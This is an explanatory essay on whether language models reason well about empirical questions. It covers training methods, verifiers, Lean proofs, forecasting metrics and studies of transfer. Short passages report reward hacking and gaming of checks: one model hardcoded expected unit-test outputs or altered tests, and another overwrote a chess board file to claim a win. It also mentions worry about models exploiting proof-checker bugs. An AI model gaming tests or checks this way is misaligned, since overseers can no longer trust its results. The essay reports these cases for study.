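# Can language models reason well from text about empirical matters?

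## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. The models have become very strong at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. But many of the questions people want answered are empirical, meaning that they can be settled only by observing the world. Examples include whether a tax cut raised employment, whether a drug will work in older patients, what a box of witness statements shows, and who will win the next election. For such questions, a language model has to rely mostly on what people have written about the world. People disagree about how well models reason from this text, and they disagree even more about the cause of any weakness.

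### How developers make a language model

Language models are first trained to predict text. Developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, but knowing some medicine makes it easier to predict the end of "the fever fell after the doctor gave her", and over trillions of tokens the parameters come to hold a great deal of information about the world. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the usual sources of training data: public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text that other models wrote.

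A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the next steps. Developers train the model to predict good responses to example instructions. Then they ask people to rank alternative responses, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards predicted approval. That is a serious limit for factual questions, because a rater who does not know whether a drug works can judge only whether the answer looks sound.

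Training on checked answers became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its o1 models. The policy researcher Helen Toner describes the procedure in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. In her account, the model gets a problem and writes out a chain of reasoning, and training makes that kind of reasoning more likely if it led to a correct answer and less likely if it did not. Nathan Lambert gives the sum of all primes below 20 as an example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training. A few lines of code return a reward of 1 if the response contains the number 77. For a programming problem, the check runs the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs the developers already know. A program that decides whether an answer is correct without human judgment is called a verifier, and training against one is called reinforcement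 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No such check exists for Lambert's contrasting example, a request to explain opportunity cost in economics.

The difference affects how capable training can make a model. Toner points out that next-token prediction pulls a model towards reproducing human performance, since humans wrote most of the text, while training against a verifier doesn't limit the model to that level.

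### Three meanings of "from text alone"

"Reasoning from text alone" may mean that a model learned only from text, that it answers without any documents to consult, or that it can read but cannot make its own observations. People often cite results about one of these as if they were about another.

Few leading models have learned only from text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists images, audio and video in the training data alongside text and code, and Anthropic's *Models overview* says that every current Claude model accepts images as input. If Gemini correctly answers a question about how a vase breaks, that doesn't show that text was enough to learn the answer, because Gemini may have learned it from video. The evidence has to come from models that researchers know were trained only on text. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott reports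 that such models are somewhat sensitive to whether an event is physically plausible and to what the characters in a passage believe, though less so than people. He had expected otherwise, because he assumed that readers draw on experience with rocks and vases to work out what "it" refers to in "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke", but some text-only models respond much as people do.

Closed-book reasoning means answering from what a model stored in its parameters during training. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which trained models to answer questions without an accompanying article or search. Anthropic's system card reports a test of this kind that covers 41 topics and sorts each answer into correct, incorrect or declined. Mythos 5.1's net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was 0.57 on a scale where 1 means every answer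 was correct. A high score shows that a model has a large and fairly reliable memory, but it shows much less about what the model can work out.

In open-document reasoning, the model has documents supplied by a user or found by a search, but it cannot run an experiment or question a witness. The most useful evidence comes from giving the same model the same questions with and without the documents. *NanoKnow* (2026) did this with a family of small models. All of them became much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from their own training data. The relative gain was smaller for the larger models, which had memorized more. So a model can fail to produce a fact it was trained on unless it is given the text.

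*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) separates memory from reading more drastically, by training models on anonymized text so that they learn few facts about particular people and things. On one closed-book test, such a model with about three billion parameters answered 3.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 40.3 percent for its ordinary counterpart. Yet models trained this way gave more trustworthy probabilities than ordinary ones when they had a passage to read. Both experiments used small models and questions whose answers appear in a passage, a task very different from weighing a file of conflicting evidence. Still, they show that closed-book scores are a poor guide to how well a model reasons with documents available, which is how anyone who wants a serious answer to an empirical question will use it.

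### Formal and empirical questions

The answer to a formal question follows from stated rules. Whether 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 is prime is a formal question, and so is whether a certain sorting program returns a sorted list for every possible input. An empirical question depends on how the world is, and only observation, or a record of observation, can settle it. Examples include whether a rise in a city's minimum wage reduced employment and whether a new compound will dissolve in water at room temperature. David Hume drew much the same distinction in the eighteenth century, between relations of ideas and matters of fact.

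Many practical tasks involve both formal and empirical questions. Suppose an economist writes a program to forecast unemployment. The program computes exactly what its equations prescribe and passes every test. But one equation sets household spending at a fixed share of income, and in a recession households spend a smaller share. The forecast is therefore wrong, and further testing against the equations would not reveal the error.

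In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) raised the same problem about the American missile-warning system that in 1960 mistook the rising moon for an attack. Smith doubted that proving such a program correct should make anyone feel safer. Peter Ladkin, who discusses the argument, explains that engineers first form a model of the problem and then write a program in its terms, so a proof about the program does not establish how the model relates to the world. If a language model writes the economist's program flawlessly, that is evidence of its formal skill, but an ordinary coding test does not measure how well it chooses the equations.

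"Formal" does not mean "easy to check". Toner separates being easy to verify from having a definite answer. Whether a chemical reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes laboratory work. Checking whether a poem satisfies a list of constraints is quick, even though no single poem is the right answer. Formal problems can also take about as long to check as to solve. Jason Wei's example, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, is the sum of two 900-digit numbers. He also observes that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. This is also true of some empirical questions. The result of a clinical trial that ended in 2019 is on file, so a program can instantly compare a model's prediction with it.

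### Three explanations for a shortfall

If models do turn out weaker on empirical questions than on formal ones, there are three explanations to consider, and they imply different remedies.

The feedback explanation attributes the problem to training. Wei states its central claim as a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of verifying solutions to it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Feedback is tight when it is quick, inexpensive, exact and available for any number of attempts, and loose when it lacks one or more of these. Wei's example of a loose case is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. On this explanation, whether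 a task is empirical matters only because so many empirical tasks have loose feedback. It predicts that training should improve performance on empirical tasks that developers can score quickly, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather or the results of experiments already on file. If performance on these tasks doesn't improve after serious attempts, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

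Toner considers it an open question how far skill from automatically graded tasks carries over to other tasks. If much of it does, a model might reason well about diets after training mostly on mathematics, and loose feedback would matter less than Wei's law suggests.

According to the text explanation, the written record leaves out what the answer requires. In the modest version, nobody measured the relevant thing, or nobody published it. In the ambitious version, words cannot express some kinds of knowledge at all, such as how a failing bearing sounds to an experienced mechanic. If either version is right, better training on the same text will not help, but new observations will. The modest version is easy to test by adding the missing measurement and seeing whether the answer improves. The ambitious version is much harder to test because, as Trott explains, a test for a text-only model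 has to put the task into words. If words can express the task and its solution, a model could in principle learn the solution from words, perhaps in a different way than people do. So a failure on a written test can show that existing models have not learned something from text, but it can hardly show that no model could.

The unpredictability explanation is that some outcomes depend on accidents, or on so many small causes that nobody can foresee them, so neither the training nor the text is at fault. If so, human experts with the same information should do about as badly as the models. But a tie between models and experts is weak evidence by itself, because experts can do badly for other reasons. A political commentator who seldom checks old predictions, for example, also suffers from loose feedback. The evidence is stronger if nothing else does better either, including simple statistical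 formulas and people with a record of accurate forecasts. If a model clearly beats the experts, at least part of the outcome was predictable.

All three explanations can apply to the same question. For the bison diet, a trial would take years, few people have eaten that way and left records, and health varies so much between individuals that even a good trial might leave the answer unclear. The informative comparisons change one of these factors and keep the others fixed, for example by training on outcomes that are known quickly while using the same documents, or by adding a measurement without further training.

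### Memory, confidence and scores

A model can seem to reason when it is only remembering. Testers usually guard against this by using the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the model's training text. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But an older version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two cutoffs for each model, a training data cutoff and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For one model these were January 2026 and August 2025. A tester who relied on the August date could mistake the model's patchy memory of the next five months for prediction.

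Contamination is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training text or in pages the model can retrieve. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33 percent without tools on 49 research-level mathematics problems, which the test's makers drew from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026. The model's cutoff was the same month, and Anthropic reports that it could not rule out that some of the abstracts were in the training data. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search the web during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model read every transcript, and it marked an answer wrong after confirming that Fable 5.1 had found it on such a site. For forecasts, the cleanest protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet, although the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

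Answers to empirical questions often come as probabilities, and a single forecast can rarely be right or wrong. If a model puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and the day stays dry, the estimate may still have been right. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days that got a 70 percent forecast. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning has excellent calibration, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

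The Brier score also rewards telling the days apart. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast, *o* is the outcome and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. The last column below shows the average score over many events that each have a true probability of 80 percent.

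| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Stating the true chance gives the best average score, so bluffing and excessive caution both make it worse. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds cannot average below 0.16 in this example. That remainder is unpredictability in the strict sense, and training or reading can reduce it only by revealing something that splits the events into likelier and less likely ones. The remainder also differs between sets of questions. If only one event in ten on a list happens, a forecaster who says 0.1 every time scores 0.09 with no insight into any of them. Brier scores are therefore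 comparable only on the same questions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* compares models on the same questions. When the models had a passage to read, those with little stored knowledge scored 0.187 and the ordinary ones scored 0.214.

Some predictions concern sizes, such as how strongly each of several treatments will work. Rank correlation then measures how well the predicted order matches the real one. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the exact reverse. In Spearman's version one takes the difference *d* between the predicted and the actual rank of each of *n* items and computes

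$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With five treatments and only the last two swapped, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the result is 0.9. The measure ignores the size of the effects, so a model that predicts every effect at ten times its true size still scores 1. That score is good enough for choosing which treatment to try first, but it can't show whether any of them is worth the cost.

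## Fast, exact checking in mathematics, code and games

The feedback explanation is easiest to examine in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can give fast, exact feedback. If such feedback makes models strong, they should be strong in these areas.

### Learning from checked attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as Lambert describes it, the model writes several answers to each of many questions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters towards the answers that the verifier accepts, and the process repeats with the same questions. Ordinary training on example answers goes through its data once or twice, but RLVR may go through a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert's group first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but that name didn't quite fit because a verifier doesn't need a stored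 correct answer. For example, a set of tests can accept any of the many programs that do a job.

A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It judges each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt *i* from its reward *r*:

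$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts somewhat more probable and every token in the wrong ones less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap on the size of each step keeps one lucky group of attempts from changing the model too much.

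A correct attempt is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem on 30 percent of its attempts will produce a group with both successes and failures about 94 percent of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain a success. Developers therefore commonly filter training problems to get the right difficulty.

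The method also assigns credit crudely, because it judges each attempt as a whole. A correct attempt may include a false step that happened not to matter, and training reinforces that step along with the rest. If an attempt has nine good steps and a slip in the last line, training treats all of it as a failure. These errors in credit partly cancel out over many attempts.

Oin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, studied which problems models get better at solving after GRPO training. In their main experiment, they sampled 64 answers from a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to each problem in a set of school-level competition mathematics, before and after training. The model became much more reliable on problems that it already solved some of the time. On training problems with a 40 percent success rate, it improved by about 45 percentage points. But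 training did not enable it to solve any test problem that it had been unable to solve before, a limit they called a "coverage wall". In an artificial task, a model could get past the wall if it tried new kinds of step and could reuse them on problems with a similar structure.

Much larger models have now proved theorems that no person had proved, so the coverage wall is not a limit on what training can achieve. But the arithmetic of the eight failures applies to a model of any size.

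### What each checker guarantees

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored answer. It doesn't check the reasoning, so in Lambert's example of summing the primes below 20, a muddled derivation that ends in 77 gets the full reward. This matters more when there are few possible answers, since blind guessing on a true-or-false question gets the reward half the time. If the stored answer is wrong, training teaches the model the error.

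For programs, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which compare the program's outputs with known correct ones. Lambert gives the example of a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number (each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it), with three tests that check the values for 0, 1 and 10. A program that passes is right for those three inputs, but it could contain only a list of the three expected answers and fail on every other input. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated in this way, by returning the expected values, or changed the tests. Developers can add more tests, hidden tests and random inputs, which make cheating harder but don't rule it out.

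Unit tests can also miss faults in an honest solution. The program in Lambert's example is correct for every input, but none of the three tests would reveal how slow it is. It recalculates the same smaller values so many times that an ordinary computer would take millions of years to find the 100th Fibonacci number.

Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical arguments, offer a much stronger guarantee. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small component called the kernel carries out this check. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a professor or a language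 model wrote the proof. A Lean proof about a program or a function can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas unit tests sample only a few.

Lean cannot check that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the system, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. The formal version fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody would notice this mistake because it makes the statement impossible to prove. But a different mistake could make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivial, and Lean would then accept an easy proof of it.

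An expert can catch such a slip in two lines, but it is harder when the statement depends on many definitions. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November 2026 Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. Sometimes the code is about something else. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but anyone who saw "Lean code available" might have assumed so.

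The kernel may also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people then worried that a model would exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to. The community guards against it by running the same proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner made one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement.

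### Games

The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can score as many games as it has time to play. This made games a major early success for learning from exact feedback. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study and only the final result of each game as its reward. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

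A win shows only that the moves were good enough to beat that opponent. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues exploited this weakness in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of their games by steering KataGo into an unusual kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged. The second program was a poor player and lost to amateurs. Self-play had rarely produced such encirclements, so KataGo had never had to learn how to handle them.

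Language models learn chess differently, from game records and chess books. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for general-purpose models, which received each position as text and could not consult a chess program. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost every game of its first match because it kept proposing illegal moves. Even the winner was far weaker than a dedicated chess program. These models are now several generations old, so the results are little evidence of how well the latest ones play. But they show that a perfect verifier is not enough to make a model good at a task. Chess results were as easy to check as mathematics answers, yet the same models were already very good at competition mathematics, most likely because developers had put much more training into it.

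A model can also win without playing well. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview, when told to beat the chess engine Stockfish, sometimes overwrote the file that held the board position to give itself a winning position. A check of the result alone would have counted this as a win.

### What these fields had produced by December 2026

In software, models went from writing short functions to working on their own for long stretches. At the time of GPT-5.4, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the company's paid coding agent as able to work for an hour and restructure an entire code base, or to find and exploit security holes (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*). Models have improved since, and now often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

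Formal proofs are large software projects too. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September has 13 million lines of Lean and, according to Hales, took 11 days. The theorem was already known, so the job was to translate and complete the argument in a form that Lean would accept. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has 500,000 lines. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs tend to be wordy. After one AI system formalized a sphere-packing result in 24 dimensions, pruning cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

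New theorems also came quickly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the run of results from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known question of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow that includes an external force, and published a Lean proof. The October release had 722 papers, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code. Three papers without any have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a complete formal proof rules out.

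On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that dates from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which controls how the prime numbers are spread out. According to Williams, forecasters with strong records had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

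The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to have read before the Lean community certified it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they could be sure it was correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof, working from an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker, Con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker needed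 about 28 minutes.

Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers that closely resembles the more familiar determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The new proofs show that no fixed power is enough for the permanent.

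On November 24 OpenAI settled how many operations it takes to compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies (Maier 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). Since 1965 the standard method has used about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. OpenAI proved that about *N*√(log *N*) operations are necessary, and that this many are sufficient up to a very small extra power of the logarithm. The proof is written in Lean, and an independent blogger rebuilt it within a day on a personal computer. When the blogger altered the statement to claim a different exponent, the tool for comparing statements correctly rejected it.

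The Lean proof establishes a theorem about the number of steps in an idealized circuit. That count leaves out the time spent fetching data from memory, which takes up most of the time in real programs, and the theorem allows constants that might be too large or delicate for a real machine to handle. The best possible saving is also modest. The new method replaces a logarithm with its square root, and with a million samples the logarithm is roughly 20, so the saving is a factor of four or five before any hidden overhead. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the old method. Whether anyone can build a faster scanner from the new one is an empirical question that the proof does not address.

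OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse takes one onto the other. The conjecture said that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, with no sharp corners in the map or its inverse. A single "exotic" sphere that fails to match refutes this, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover, and give a second route to the main result using methods that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted but pointed out that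 this second route has no Lean proof yet, and joked that it might be nonsense.

A correct proof may still be of little use to a reader. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce a version of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical prose passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In messages that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that one of the October papers, which proves a conjecture she had worked on for many years, was impossible to read without help from AI. Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not people can follow it, so if a model's reward depends only on Lean's verdict, training does nothing to make its proofs intelligible.

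### How much less a forecast reveals

Compare this with what one learns when an event resolves. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.7, and one model says 0.7 while another says 0.6. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecast wins by 0.07. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecast loses by 0.13. On average the better forecaster gains

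$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01$$

per question. But the result of any one question varies far more than that. The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, so their standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. The standard error of an average over *n* questions is this figure divided by √*n*. For the expected gain of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, one needs

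$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.0917}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 336$$

questions. Even with 336, the better forecaster would clear the threshold only about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 680 questions. Bigger errors are easier to detect. If the second model says 0.5 instead of 0.6, about 84 questions are enough.

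The questions also have to be independent. If a hundred of them ask about seats in the same election, one late swing in opinion could decide most of them, and they would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent questions. Each question also has to resolve before it can be scored, whereas a Lean check of the Riemann proof takes minutes and its result doesn't depend on luck.

Training doesn't require each comparison to be this certain, because weak signals from many questions eventually add up to the right direction. But in this example, the outcome of a single question favours the worse forecast 30 percent of the time. A sound proof checker never scores a wrong proof above a right one, so a model can learn much more from each attempt.

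### Does checking explain the lead?

According to The Decoder, Karpathy argues that training can automate a task if somebody can verify the result, whereas traditional programming could automate a task if somebody could specify it. This is close to Wei's law. It would explain why the same company could offer an agent that restructures a code base and a voice assistant that makes mistakes on silly questions, though Karpathy also points out that the free voice mode ran on an older model. Progress has been slower, or at least harder to measure, in fields such as writing and consulting, where nobody has a clear measure of success.

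The record of 2026 fits this account well, but it can't isolate the effect of exact checkers. Mathematics and code also have plenty of written material and very heavy investment from companies that employ mathematicians and programmers. Any of these could have contributed to the lead.

History also shows that a checker is not enough. Lean is more than ten years old, and other proof assistants are decades older, but for most of that time language models could not write a proof worth checking. Lambert notes that this kind of training seems to have become workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model must already know a good deal before it can benefit from a verifier. The group of eight failures would lead us to expect this, because a checker has nothing to reward until the model has learned enough from predicting text for some attempts to succeed.

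Some formal problems remain unsolved although Lean could check a solution. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open at the start of December 2026, as was the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry whose statement alone takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of the standard library. These problems are consistent with Karpathy's claim that verifiable tasks are easier to automate, since he does not claim that all of them are easy. But they show that being able to check a proof is very different from knowing how to find one. It is also hard to predict which problems will stay unsolved. In November OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theorist Aaronson (2026) admits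 that he had never expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof that P and NP differ.

RLVR could not teach a model to guess a random 20-character password, even though a computer can confirm a correct guess at once. A wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, and practice on other passwords doesn't help. RLVR has more to work with in mathematics, because a hard theorem breaks down into lemmas that Lean can check separately, and almost any problem has easier versions that a model can sometimes solve. Programming tasks also come in every size. Lambert says progress in RLVR comes mainly from the variety and depth of the verifiable problems that developers can supply.

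So Karpathy's account should add that a model needs both a checker and a large supply of problems that it can solve sometimes but not always. This matters for empirical questions because a program can write a million new algebra exercises and check the answers, but a developer who runs out of finished clinical trials has to wait for doctors to run more.

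## Whether that training carries over, and substitutes for a checker

A shortage of finished trials would matter less if practice on algebra and code also made models better at weighing evidence. Toner mentions habits that models seem to have learned from such practice, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or splitting a problem into parts. These should be useful almost anywhere. If the benefit is small, developers need another source of feedback for empirical questions. They have tried using language models as judges, training on forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and predicting the results of experiments instead of running them.

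### From mathematics to medicine and law

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 downloadable models with the same models before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which covered medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on tests from the fields a model had trained in, but fell by 3.19 points on the other tests.

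In the field they were trained on, the 18 models' results ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 30, and eight models got worse. Outside that field, twelve got worse and six improved, one of them by 24 points. The clearest pattern was that training on either mathematics or code improved scores on the other. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. But models trained on mathematics, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests.

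These models also differed in their data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a different field. None of the copies improved significantly outside its own field. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics but lost 1.8 elsewhere, because a drop on knowledge-intensive tests outweighed some improvement in code. With the same mathematics training, a different model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere.

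The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions got better at mathematics and worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that legal, financial and medical questions have no common pattern of reasoning to learn. Another likely reason is that a model this small lacks many of the facts needed, and rewarding correct answers can't supply a fact that the model never produces.

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. Seven of the 18 starting models, and the one in the main controlled experiment, had already been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with RLVR. Any general benefit they got from that reasoning was there before the comparison began. Some scores also seem to result from models failing to give answers in the expected format. One starting model scored 3.26 percent on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions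 answered yes, no or maybe, where guessing would get about a third right. Its fall to 1.28 percent after training on finance is therefore very little evidence about medical reasoning.

Other studies found more transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its results on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. Training it to imitate worked solutions gave uneven results on other reasoning tasks and no improvement, or a decline, on tasks that need little reasoning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four fields (mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning) and tested them in the other three. Scores rose above the original model's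 in nine of the twelve combinations, including all three that tested general reasoning.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately, in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a verifier supplied the reward, performance on open-ended requests soon stopped improving, whatever the training questions, and further gains required a reward model. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. This suggests that much of the gain in small models comes from bringing out skills they already have, and that several kinds of reward can do this.

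So some skill carries over, but how much depends on the model and the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of this research, attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the original model suited the target task. The medical and legal tests in these comparisons have stored answers, many of which a well-read person could know, so they can't show whether training on mathematics helps a model predict a result that nobody has observed yet.

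### New ability, or old ability made reliable

Researchers also disagree about what RLVR does within mathematics. They often measure pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR-trained models solve more problems than the original models when each gets one attempt, but that the original models solve more when each gets tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the set within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

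For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5 percent of its attempts. Training raises the rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 percent. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

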